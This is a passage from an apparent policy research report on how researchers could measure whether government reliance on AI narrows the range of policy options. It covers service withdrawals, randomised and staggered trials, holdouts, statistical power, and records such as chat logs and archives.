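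The Russian and Chinese comparison groups have changed since 2023. China still blocks ChatGPT. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) records that every attempt to reach ChatGPT from China failed in network tests between 12 and 25 April 2026. Every attempt to reach Claude's website succeeded, but the tests don't show whether people there could open an account. Chinese programmers can use DeepSeek and Qwen, so they now have AI despite the block.

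Russia is similar. www1.ru's *The Game is Over* (2026) reports that many Russians bought ChatGPT subscriptions from resellers until OpenAI tightened its checks this spring, which raised prices several-fold. Fewer people in Russia can now use ChatGPT, but this does not necessarily make the country a better baseline. Russia has its own models, such as GigaChat, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as niche products made mainly for the state sector, so Russian ministries may be among the country's heavier users of AI.

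The mathematics forums no longer work as a baseline either, because AI models have become much better at mathematics. Researchers can still use Russia and China to estimate effects specific to American models, but not any effect that all the models share.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The largest interruption so far took place in June 2026. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. It runs on the same technology as Mythos 5, a more powerful model for a small group of users. On 12 June, the company received an export-control order from the US government.

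The order barred access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In a blog post under the same title, the programmer Willison (2026) reported losing access at 9:59 pm. He received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover.

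*Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to Amazon researchers who had used Fable 5 to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same weaknesses. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

On paper, this is the event that comparisons between countries can't provide. Every government lost the same models on the same evening, so a before-and-after comparison would include any spillovers between them. In practice, it tested very little, for several reasons:

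- The models had been available for three days, and no ministry can come to depend on a model in that time.
- Officials who had used Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor within minutes, so governments' reliance on AI probably hardly fell.
- No country kept access, so there was no baseline except the previous week.
- Fable 5 came back changed. Anthropic had added safeguards that passed some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, and users complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

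Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained Mythos 5 a few days before everyone else. Researchers could compare them with similar organisations that had to wait, though only on questions of cybersecurity. They might also use the time window from Wu, who followed new trading programs from seven days before to fourteen days after each of six announcements in 2026 about AI access or usage limits. The same window would cover the first two weeks of the June withdrawal.

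Officials may have learned more from the June order about the risk of a cut-off than about AI's influence on their briefings. In Lukes's abnormal times, a power relaxes and people find out what they would do without it, but here the US government used its power in front of everyone who depended on it. If officials in other countries now avoid options that might anger Washington, the withdrawal will have narrowed their policy choices, and the return of Fable 5 won't necessarily widen them again. The Italian shares that failed to rebound suggest how this could happen.

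### One country or one government

An order aimed at a single country would be a better test because other countries would keep their access, but there are few clear cases. GZERO Media reported that in 2024 OpenAI stopped developers in China from building tools on its models. ChatGPT was already unavailable there, and Chinese developers could turn to Chinese models.

The US blocks on AI tools that Chi Onwurah mentioned may make Britain another case. The Straits Times' report of her remark doesn't identify the tools or the dates. If she meant the June order, Britain lost no more than everyone else. If she meant tools that went to American agencies but not to British ones, researchers could compare what the two groups of agencies did next.

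Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in February 2026 President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of them. Agencies that had relied on Claude had to change their tools, while those that used other companies' models did not. Comparing the two groups would avoid differences between countries, but it would show the effect of changing providers rather than of losing AI, since agencies could still use AI from other companies.

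Orders based on nationality may become more precise. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With these controls, a company could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners. Researchers could then compare foreign ministries that lost access with American agencies that kept it, though the comparison would not be a very good one because the agencies' own government would have imposed the order.

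### What an interruption leaves closed

Suppose a finance ministry has used the same AI system for four years, and the system seldom suggests a land tax. If the system fails for a month, the ministry works from its most recent briefings, which don't mention a land tax either, and the officials who would have proposed one may have left. The loss came from years of briefings, so a month without them would not reverse it. A researcher who counts the open options before and during the failure will therefore find no difference and may wrongly conclude that AI had no effect.

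An interruption shows more if the ministry moves to another system. In an earlier example, two systems each closed 20 of 100 options, and 15 of these were the same. If a ministry switched from one system to the other, five options might reopen over time while five others closed. The reopening would be good evidence that the old system had kept those five off the list.

Lost skill can make AI look helpful even when it has done harm. In the four-country example, country A went from 60 options to 34, and its own reliance on AI caused 16 of the 26 losses. Suppose it has also stopped replacing its analysts, and the few who remain can estimate the costs of only 24 options without AI. Officials then treat the other options as closed because they can't prepare them.

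| Situation | Options open in country A |
|---|---|
| No government ever adopted AI | 60 |
| Other governments adopted AI, but A never did | 50 |
| A and the others use AI | 34 |
| A suddenly loses AI after its analysts have gone | 24 |

A study of the interruption would compare 34 with 24 and conclude that AI keeps 10 options open in country A. That is the right comparison for predicting what would happen if the AI failed tomorrow. To judge whether adopting AI was a mistake, a minister would need to compare 34 with 50, which shows that A lost 16 options by adopting it. If the interruption lasted, the ministry could hire and train analysts, and its width might climb from 24 towards 50, but this could take years, and most interruptions last hours or weeks.

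People don't always lose skill, however. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the agents kept working at their faster pace, probably because they had learned from it. Comparing normal days with outages would miss this gain too. Similarly, a ministry that learned about a new kind of tax from an AI system would still have that option during an outage. Such comparisons can therefore miss both the options AI has added and those it has removed, and the outage itself can cause a temporary loss.

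The inexperienced programmers in Italy are a partial exception, since they did more and better work as soon as ChatGPT was banned. If AI narrows a ministry's choices mainly because busy officials accept its first answer, a ban might widen those choices just as quickly, but no one seems to have checked this.

Even a perfect study of a ban in one country would estimate only the effect of that country giving up the AI on its own, not the loss that all countries share. For example, Italian officials who lost access to ChatGPT could still read French and German papers written with its help.

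### Before the next interruption

In June, less than five hours passed between the government's letter and the moment Willison lost access. Researchers can't design a study in that time, so they would need to have several things ready:

- Records of which AI systems each team uses and how much, updated at least monthly. An anonymous survey could add the tools that officials use without permission.
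- A list of the alternatives each ministry can switch to. Afterwards, researchers would need to know which ones it used, because a ministry that moved to another model within an hour did not stop using AI.
- Officials' answers to the fixed list of 100 options, collected every few months. If they normally change their minds about three options between surveys, losing two during a ban means little.
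- The number of staff who can cost a policy without AI. This would help separate the effects of lost skill from those of the AI system's suggestions.
- A register of legal orders and cancelled contracts, with the dates, products and countries affected. Wu's register of outages could be a model.
- A short questionnaire and a plan for analysing the answers, both published in advance.

The questionnaire should have separate questions about options that officials had not thought of, options they could not prepare in time, and options they avoided for fear of a provider or a foreign government, because a combined total could stay the same while each of the three changed. Officials should answer it in the first week, again just before access returns, and once more about six months later, when the disruption would be over but any new caution about Washington would still be visible.

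## Can governments create comparison groups on purpose?

A government that buys AI can decide in advance which officials get it and when, so researchers can prepare, which they can't do for an unannounced ban. If the government assigns access by lottery, in what economists call a randomised trial, an agency that has just lost its analysts is as likely to get AI as to go without it. This removes the main weakness of comparing heavy users with light users, whose circumstances differed before AI arrived.

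The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, tells officials to think about evaluation as early as possible when designing an AI project. According to Global Government Forum's *New guidance issued to help UK government departments evaluate AI’s impact*, the guidance also recommends randomised trials for new AI products. Most published government trials fall short of that advice, and they usually measure staff time saved.

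### Trials so far

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, between October 2024 and March 2025. The department gave licences to 3,549 staff and compared survey answers from 1,716 of them with answers from 2,535 staff without a licence. It estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day on routine tasks such as writing emails (DWP, 2026).

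Staff had volunteered for the licences or been nominated by colleagues, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and they reported the minutes saved themselves. The estimate was about 11 minutes before the researchers adjusted for each person's interest in AI, and higher afterwards. Assigning the licences by lot would have balanced that interest between the two groups. In April 2025, a few weeks after the survey, the department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot, so nobody could repeat the comparison with colleagues who had none.

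Even so, this was an improvement on earlier British trials. According to DWP, neither the Department for Business and Trade's pilot nor a cross-government experiment with 20,000 civil servants had a formal comparison group. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the business department's trial covered 1,000 staff and found time savings but no evidence of higher productivity. The Australian Government distributed more than 5,700 Copilot licences in the first half of 2024, but agencies nominated the staff who received them.

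The Central Bank of Ireland ran a randomized trial with 143 of its staff, which Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*. All the participants first completed a test without AI. The bank then chose at random who could use a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for the main task. The graders didn't know who had used it.

On questions about insurance companies' reports, staff with AI scored 17 per cent higher than staff without it and took an average of 33 minutes instead of 50. On a data analysis task, they scored 12 per cent lower. The questions came with a marking scheme or a known correct answer, so the trial could show whether AI helped staff find an answer, but not how many different answers they would have thought of. One extra question, such as asking for every way the bank could respond to an insurer in trouble, would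 have given a rough measure of this with little extra work.

### Waiting lists and holdouts

A government could create a comparison group at little extra cost by introducing AI in random order. Suppose it gives an AI assistant to 40 agencies in four randomly chosen waves of ten, six months apart. Officials in all 40 agencies answer questions about the fixed list of 100 options before the first wave and every six months afterwards. At each date, researchers compare the agencies that have the assistant with those still waiting for it.

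A staggered rollout lets researchers estimate how an agency's own AI use affects its range of policy options in the early months. The longest comparison lasts 18 months, from when the first wave starts until the last wave starts, so it would detect little of a loss that takes five years to develop. Agencies may also lose options while they wait, for example if they stop hiring analysts in anticipation, which would make the estimated effect too small. The drawback is mostly delay, which a government that trains its staff in stages would have anyway.

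To measure losses that build up slowly, a government could keep some agencies off AI for many years. Researchers call these agencies a holdout. Comparing them with agencies that use AI would then capture the effects of analysts retiring and skills fading, which probably matter most for policy choice.

Keeping AI out of a holdout is difficult. Officials can use ChatGPT on their own phones, and software companies add AI features to ordinary programs. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the gap in width by the difference in reliance, as in the four-country example, but only if they can measure secret use accurately. The correction also does not account for options that holdout officials drop because other agencies' AI-assisted briefings no longer mention them.

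### Rival systems and months off

Governments could also assign each agency's AI system by lottery. This would separate the effect of a model from the effect of the country that chose it, which comparing India using one model with Britain using another can't do. The trial would measure only differences between systems, so it would miss options that every system leaves out, and current models have a lot in common. Agencies that exchange drafts would make the differences even harder to detect, and a company may replace its model halfway through the trial.

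The government would pay for several contracts and security reviews. In return, it would have a working alternative if one provider cut it off.

In a switchback design, an agency works with AI in some randomly chosen periods and without it in the others. Researchers compare each agency with itself, so permanent differences between agencies don't bias the results and they need fewer agencies. The design estimates the effect of having AI available this month in an agency that has already used it for some time.

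An agency that goes a month without the AI system starts that month with the previous month's briefings and habits, just as it would in an outage. Statisticians call this carry-over and usually deal with it by discarding data from the first part of each period. Discarding a week or two helps if the old habits fade that quickly, but not if policy options that were closed off take years to reopen.

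Officials can also postpone a difficult paper until the AI is available again, which makes the periods without it look easier than they were. Switchbacks are therefore best for testing quick effects, such as busy officials accepting the first answer they get. Switchbacks are also disruptive, because staff have to change how they work every few weeks.

### Two teams, one brief

A ministry can also give two teams the same brief and let only one of them use AI. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, tried this in 2024 for two UK ministries. In its *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, two researchers separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One used no AI, and the other used ChatGPT, Claude and two AI research tools. The AI-assisted review took 23 per cent less time.

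PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025) reports that 16 references appeared only in the human review, 18 only in the AI-assisted one, and 4 in both, an overlap of 4 out of 38, or about 11 per cent. Counting the references in each review would have missed this difference, because the totals were 20 and 22. Each review reached three conclusions, two of which were similar across the reviews.

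This is the closest any of these trials came to measuring a range of options, but two people can't show much. The two researchers might have chosen equally different sources if neither had used AI. To find out, a ministry could give each brief to four teams, two with AI and two without. If the two human teams' lists of options overlapped by 40 per cent and the two AI-assisted teams' lists by 70 per cent, AI would be making the advice more alike, even if all four lists were equally long.

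Parallel teams provide a numerical estimate of what AI adds to or removes from a particular piece of advice, and they identify the missing options. The human-only team still reads newspapers and research papers that people wrote with AI, so its advice doesn't show what governments would have produced before AI. It may also work unusually hard because it knows it is competing with a machine. If a brief takes two people three weeks, adding a human-only team to 12 briefs a year takes 72 person-weeks, or roughly one and a half full-time officials. Most ministries in rich countries could afford that, and no agency would have to give up AI.

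### Varying the share of users

All these designs compare officials who have AI with officials who don't, so any loss common to both groups cancels out. Researchers can measure some of that loss by also varying the share of agencies that get AI. They first randomly choose what share of agencies in each region will get AI, then randomly choose the agencies within each region.

The invented example below uses the earlier rule. An agency loses 20 options through its own full use of AI. Every agency in a region also loses 20 options multiplied by the share of agencies there that use AI.

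| Share of agencies with AI | Options lost by non-users | Options lost by users | Gap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 75% | 15 | 35 | 20 | 30 |
| 100% | – | 40 | – | 40 |

The non-users' losses show the spillovers, because they rise from 0 to 15 as more of their neighbours adopt AI. The gap between users and non-users does not, because it is 20 in every mixed region. Comparing the regions at 0 and 100 per cent gives a loss of 40 when everyone in a region uses AI.

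A French experiment on unemployment shows how much this can change a conclusion. In 2007 the Ministry of Labour began paying private agencies to give intensive help to graduates under 30 who had been looking for work for at least six months. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) examines whether the graduates who got help took jobs from those who didn't. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five levels, offering help to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible graduates. They then chose the individual graduates at random.

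The main analysis covers 11,806 people who said they had no job at the start. Eight months later, graduates who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same areas who had not been offered it. But those who had not been offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas with no programme. Compared with graduates in areas with no programme, those offered help gained only about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An ordinary trial would have measured only the 2.5-point difference, which would have led to a recommendation for the programme.

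J-PAL, a research network that several of the economists belong to, adds that the gains had disappeared after 12 months. In the most competitive job markets, graduates who got no help in areas where others did were 7.7 points worse off than graduates in areas where no one got help.

The spillover of 2.1 points is only weakly significant, with up to a 10 per cent chance of a result that large if there was no spillover. Crépon and colleagues couldn't tell whether spillovers were larger in areas with a 75 per cent share than in areas with 25 per cent. Only 35 per cent of the people offered help took it up. Eligible graduates were on average only 19 per cent of young job seekers, so raising the share of graduates offered help from 25 to 75 per cent raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than ten points. A government might have the same difficulty if its officials read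 mostly foreign material, because changing how many domestic agencies use AI would barely change what they read.

The ministry paying for the experiment also weakened its comparison group. In July 2008 it launched a second programme that was more profitable for the same private agencies, which then began enrolling people from the control groups. The researchers left the last groups of job seekers out of their analysis. DWP's free version of Copilot ended the department's comparison group in much the same way.

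The French design also relies on distance. Few young French job seekers moved to find work, so an area with no programme was mostly unaffected by programmes elsewhere. Policy ideas travel more easily than people, and agencies in a region without AI would still read papers from the national capital and from abroad. In the table above, the regions at 0 per cent lose nothing, but real ones would already have lost whatever policy choice AI use in other countries removes everywhere. A share-randomised trial inside one country can therefore measure domestic spillovers but not worldwide ones.

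### How many agencies would it take?

Even a well-designed trial may be too small to detect anything. When lots divide units evenly into two groups, researchers often use this formula for the smallest effect they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 5.6 × standard deviation / √(number of units)

The 5.6 is twice the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The 1.96 comes from the usual limit of a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance of success. If widths typically differ between agencies by 10 options and there are 40 agencies, the smallest detectable effect is 5.6 × 10 / √40, or about 9 options.

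In the running example, an agency that goes from no AI to a reliance of 0.5 loses 10 options through its own use, so a trial of that size would probably be just large enough to detect the loss. Detecting a loss of 5 options would require about 125 agencies, and detecting a loss of 3 about 350. Canada has more than 200 federal bodies, and if all of them took part, the smallest detectable loss would be about 4 options.

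Researchers can lower the detection limit by surveying every agency before the trial and subtracting the differences that already existed. With 40 agencies, cutting the unexplained standard deviation from 10 to 6 would lower the limit from 9 options to about 5. The groups can also differ in size. With 10 agencies in the holdout and 30 using AI, the limit rises only from 9 options to about 10, so a government can get most of the information while keeping three-quarters of its agencies on AI. With a holdout of 4, it rises to about 15.

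If secret use of the AI systems halves the difference in reliance between the groups, it also halves the measured effect, and researchers need four times as many agencies to detect that effect.

Officials in one team write the same briefing and influence each other's use of AI, so randomizing individual officials would mix the comparison groups. The Department for Business and Trade heard that staff were less likely to use Copilot when colleagues and managers were hesitant about it. Randomizing whole teams or agencies avoids some of this mixing, but it leaves far fewer units to compare than the thousands of individual officials. Estimating spillovers leaves fewer still, because researchers have to compare regions, and forty agencies in eight regions give them only eight regions to compare.

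### People who won't go back

Comparison groups are easiest to create before people get used to AI. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced software developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. METR started a larger version with 57 developers in August 2025, but by February 2026 it had concluded that the results were unreliable.

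The main reason, according to METR (2026), is that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they were holding back some tasks for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Another compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, though it thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more.

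The new data suggested that AI now reduced task time by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but neither result ruled out zero effect. METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the data.

In a study of policy space, the same kind of refusal could bias the result in a different direction. Agencies whose analysts can still manage without AI will be more likely to join a holdout. Their width would be greater than a typical agency's would be without AI, so the comparison would overstate how much policy choice the others had lost because of AI.

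A government has some advantages over METR. It doesn't have to rely on volunteers, and it can assign the briefs, so officials can't hold back the ones they would prefer to do with AI. METR lists fixed tasks as an alternative design. But an official ordered to work without AI can easily break the rule at home, and METR's experience suggests that many would want to. METR is also considering shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay. These might work for parallel teams on a single brief, but could not measure losses that take years to appear.

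### Who pays for the comparison?

The most common objection to a holdout is that it is unfair. If AI helps an agency do its job, citizens who depend on an agency without it get a worse service because of a lottery. One reply is that governments already ration AI, often less fairly. DWP gave out its licences first come, first served, and most of its staff went without for six months. A government could also limit the holdout to teams that write policy advice, so nobody waits longer for a pension or a passport.

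The holdout's loss is also uncertain. If 50 policy officials each give up the 19 minutes a day that DWP estimated AI saves, their agency loses about 16 hours of work a day, the equivalent of roughly two full-time staff. Across ten such agencies, that is about 20 staff. The true figure could be lower, since DWP relied on self-reports and the Irish staff did worse at data analysis with AI.

The government could compensate the holdout by hiring those 20 people. The trial would then compare AI with spending the money on analysts, which is close to the choice a minister faces. However, it would no longer isolate the effect of AI. The extra analysts would also know how to cost a policy without AI, which would be useful the next time a provider or a foreign government withdrew a model.

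A harder problem is that a single government's holdout can't estimate the effect of collective exit, in which every government gives up AI. People can value leaving alone and leaving together very differently, as Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found with more than 1,000 American students. They asked how much money the students would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, in an experiment with real payments:

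| Offer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quit while others stay | would need $59 | would need $47 |
| Quit while other participating students are paid to quit too | would need $40 | would need $36 |
| Everyone taking part quits, including the student | would pay $28 | would pay $10 |

These are averages for people who already used the apps, who wanted money to leave alone but were willing to pay for everyone to leave together. Many said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. In the same exercise with navigation apps, users still valued the product when everyone would lose it, so the result for TikTok and Instagram doesn't just reflect a dislike of technology companies.

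Governments might use AI the way people use TikTok, because others do, or the way they use a map, because it is useful in itself. A holdout in one country can't show which. A trade ministry may refuse to give up AI because its negotiating partners have it, and still prefer that nobody did. Researchers could put the same three offers to finance ministries and ask how many extra analysts they would need in each case. The answers would be cheap to collect, but they would measure what ministries want, not how many policy options they have, and they would be less reliable if the offers were hypothetical.

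Bursztyn and colleagues made the collective offer believable by promising to carry it out if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Governments could make a similar pledge that takes effect only when enough others have joined, so no government would have to go first. It would still be hard to check whether a foreign ministry was secretly using AI, and a government could decline to join but still read the results.

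Governments would find it easier to agree to give up AI in a few policy fields than to give it up altogether. Suppose 30 governments choose 20 fields, such as housing, fisheries and inheritance tax. They draw lots to pick ten, and for five years they all prepare policy in those ten without AI. Researchers then compare how width changed in the two sets of fields. Since the governments give up AI in the same fields at the same time, a ministry working on fisheries would no longer read AI-assisted fisheries papers from the other 29. The comparison would therefore include most of the loss that these governments impose on one another.

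If the change in width typically varies by 10 options from field to field, a trial with 20 fields could detect a loss of about 12 or 13 options. Adding more governments would help only a little, because a fall in fish stocks or a housing crisis affects many of them at once. The average loss in the four-country example was 20 options, so the trial would probably detect it if AI caused most of that loss and little of it came from governments outside the group. Some of the loss would still spread to the comparison group through newspapers and universities, and a new tax may also close options in housing. The trial would have to begin while the 30 governments still had people who could do the work.

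## What can the records of a single government show?

Researchers can use a ministry's existing files on its past budgets to follow one decision from the first list of options to the final choice, a method political scientists call process tracing. It needs no second country, whereas thirty governments might need years to agree on a joint trial. Researchers often compare documents that officials wrote within days of each other, so a recession is unlikely to explain why an option appears in one and not in the next.

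Nobody appears to have published a trail of this kind for AI and policy options. The real cases below involve grants, chat logs and faulty references, so they are better evidence of which records survive than of how AI affects choice.

### Following the options

A researcher would take five steps:

1. Choose a decision that recurs, such as an annual budget or the periodic review of a licence, and collect every document about it, including drafts, emails and minutes.
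2. List the options that each document mentions, in order of date.
3. Mark each point where someone consulted an AI system, and note the system, the request and the answer.
4. For each option that drops out, record the stage, the person responsible and the reason given.
5. Repeat the exercise for the same decision in years before the ministry used AI.

Suppose two finance ministries are looking for ways to raise revenue in the next budget. The table shows how many options remain at each stage.

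| Stage | Ministry A | Ministry B |
|---|---|---|
| First list, from tax specialists | 12 | 12 |
| After a meeting of senior officials | 12 | 5 |
| After an AI summary | 5 | 5 |
| Briefing for the minister | 5 | 5 |

The briefings alone would not show how ministries A and B differed. In ministry A, an official pasted the specialists' paper into an AI system, asked for a two-page summary and got five options back. In ministry B, the list was already down to five when an official first used AI, to tidy the wording. Ministry B's records are therefore evidence against AI as the cause of the shorter list, provided that nobody had used a chatbot to prepare for the meeting.

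Ministry A's records don't prove that AI closed seven options, because any two-page summary leaves things out. Suppose the specialists' paper explains why three of the seven were dropped, because the minister had publicly ruled out two and a court had struck down the third. The other four, including a land tax, disappear without explanation. From 2017 to 2021, an official wrote the summary by hand and usually kept eight options. Three of the four unexplained options reached the minister in each of those years and the fourth never did, so the best estimate is that the AI summary closed three options.

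The researcher could check whether the AI system caused the omission by having it summarize the same paper 20 times and asking several officials who haven't seen its summary to write their own. If the system left out the land tax in 18 of the 20 summaries and most of the officials included it, the omission probably came from the system. This test requires the original request and the same version of the model, which the company may have withdrawn or changed.

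### What counts as evidence

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. In symbols:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if AI closed the option / its probability if AI didn't)

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds on whether the AI summary closed off the land tax or the ministry would have dropped it anyway. She estimates that if the summary was the cause, there is a 60 per cent chance that the land tax reached the minister every year before AI, and if it wasn't, a 10 per cent chance. If the files show that it did, the odds become 6 to 1 that the summary was the cause, a probability of about 86 per cent. Her two estimates are judgements, so she should write them down before she opens the files.

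If an observation is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The table sorts some likely findings by this ratio.

| Finding in the files | Bearing on whether AI narrowed the choice |
|---|---|
| An option is in the paper given to the AI system, missing from the answer and never mentioned again | For, especially if it used to survive this stage |
| Officials put the option back as soon as someone reminds them of it | For |
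| The option disappeared before anyone used AI | Against |
| The AI summary kept the option and a minister rejected it | Against |
| The AI system added an option that reached the minister | Against, and a sign of widening |
| The briefing has five options and no earlier list survives | None |
| The text contains phrases typical of a chatbot | Almost none |

### Registers and chat logs

A register of AI systems can help with the third step because it may show when a department began using a tool. Canada's federal register gives each system's status, date, users and developer, but Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or how they check its answers. Nearly a quarter of entries don't specify the data used. Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses to process visa applications, doesn't appear under that name. Das and colleagues also cite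 a separate count of 303 automated tools in Canada, only 4 per cent of which had a publicly available government assessment. Because entries describe tools instead of decisions, even a complete register wouldn't show whether anyone had used a listed chatbot for the budget.

Officials' chatbot conversations would show that, and some officials have had to release theirs. In March 2025, after a month, the UK's technology department answered a freedom-of-information request by releasing *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), which covers what Kyle, then the minister in charge, had asked in his official role. In April, a second request sought all ministers' chatbot records, along with related policies, emails and briefings, and the department refused it (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025). Two requests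 don't establish a pattern, but researchers would probably have more success asking for one team's conversations about one decision.

The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that FOI law applies to the AI output staff generate for work and to their prompts. If a tool keeps past conversations, a public authority has to search it when a request covers them. The ICO also tells authorities to move official material from these tools into their own records systems.

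American states differ on public access to these records. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that journalists asked more than two dozen Pennsylvania agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. The governor's office refused, calling them personal working papers and "internal, predecisional deliberations", and in February 2026 the state's open records agency largely agreed. A media lawyer told WVIA that a finished policy would still be public even if officials had used AI to write it. But an option trail needs the deliberations, because the rejected options appear there and not in the finished policy.

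In Washington State, which has a more open records law, a reporter obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations. The uses WVIA lists are mostly writing tasks, such as replies to residents, speeches and letters seeking funding. Many of the resulting documents had no label disclosing AI use, although state guidelines require one. A researcher who relied on labels to find where AI entered a decision would therefore miss much of its use.

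### What archives keep

Chat logs are useful only if agencies still have them when someone asks for them. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, sent to US agencies on 21 August 2026, explains which AI material they have to keep. Whether a prompt or an answer becomes a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, for example whether staff share it or rely on it for a decision, so using an AI system doesn't in itself create one.

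Suppose an official asks an AI system for ways to raise revenue, gets twelve and copies five into a briefing. Under the archivists' guidance, unused research results are probably not records, so the agency may not have to keep the other seven. If the official saves the whole answer and works from it, the answer may count as an "intermediary" record, which the agency can destroy once the next document exists. Either way, the briefing could survive without the full list. When AI helps to write a final report, the agency applies the usual rules for reports, and "the fact that AI was used is secondary".

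The National Archives also requires agencies' policies on AI material to document how they formulate "basic policies and decisions", and an agency could reasonably decide that this means keeping the seven discarded options. But each agency makes that judgement mainly for itself. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's own chatbot use.

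AI companies may hold the most complete logs, including conversations on personal accounts that a ministry doesn't know about, but researchers can't easily get them. The National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* explains that the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) generally doesn't require an agency to obtain material that a private company holds and the agency never acquired. The case for disclosure is strongest when the agency runs its own AI service and can retrieve or export the conversations, though no federal appeals court has yet ruled on chat histories. A government that wants a record of its AI use should therefore put export rights and retention periods in its contracts.

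The usage figures companies publish, such as Microsoft's national estimates, count users but don't show what officials asked. A ministry's own network logs are more informative than those figures but less informative than a record of the questions. An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that ChatGPT traffic at a British council was growing by well over a thousand users a month. Such logs could show when unofficial use began, which a researcher needs to know to choose the years for the fifth step.

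### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The fullest public record of an AI-assisted decision comes from a lawsuit over cancelled grants. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholars and museums. The grants were worth over $100 million, according to LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026). The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting body, used ChatGPT to decide which grants to cut.

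The judge reconstructed the decision from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) concluded that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over the choice of grants without legal power to do so. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has published many of the documents. It lists a spreadsheet annotated by the agency's staff and a "Detection List" of keywords, such as "tribal" and "equality", which a DOGE official drew up to identify grants. ACLS (2026) reports that the court also released two other spreadsheets, one rating each grant's involvement in diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as high, medium, low or not applicable, and one of DOGE's own review.

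These files have most of what an option trail needs: a starting list, several rounds of sorting, dates and names. Researchers could compare the spreadsheets grant by grant to see what the DOGE review added. But the administration had decided to look for DEI before anyone consulted ChatGPT, and the keyword list is evidence that people chose at least some of the criteria. Here AI helped officials narrow a list they wanted to narrow, which is different from a ministry overlooking a land tax. The case also shows why such complete files are rare. People who had lost grants went to court, but no one has the same reason to sue when a land tax drops out of a briefing.

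In other cases, readers noticed AI in a finished document. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in the spring of 2026, and the government published it for public comment on 10 April, according to the African News Agency (2026). The minister withdrew it on 26 April after journalists found that some of its sources didn't exist. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this was true of at least 10 per cent of the academic references, and takes it as a sign that AI had generated the text. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, a commentary from a Stanford University research centre, mentions similar errors in a White House health report and a threat report by the EU's cybersecurity agency. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in the EU report were wrong.

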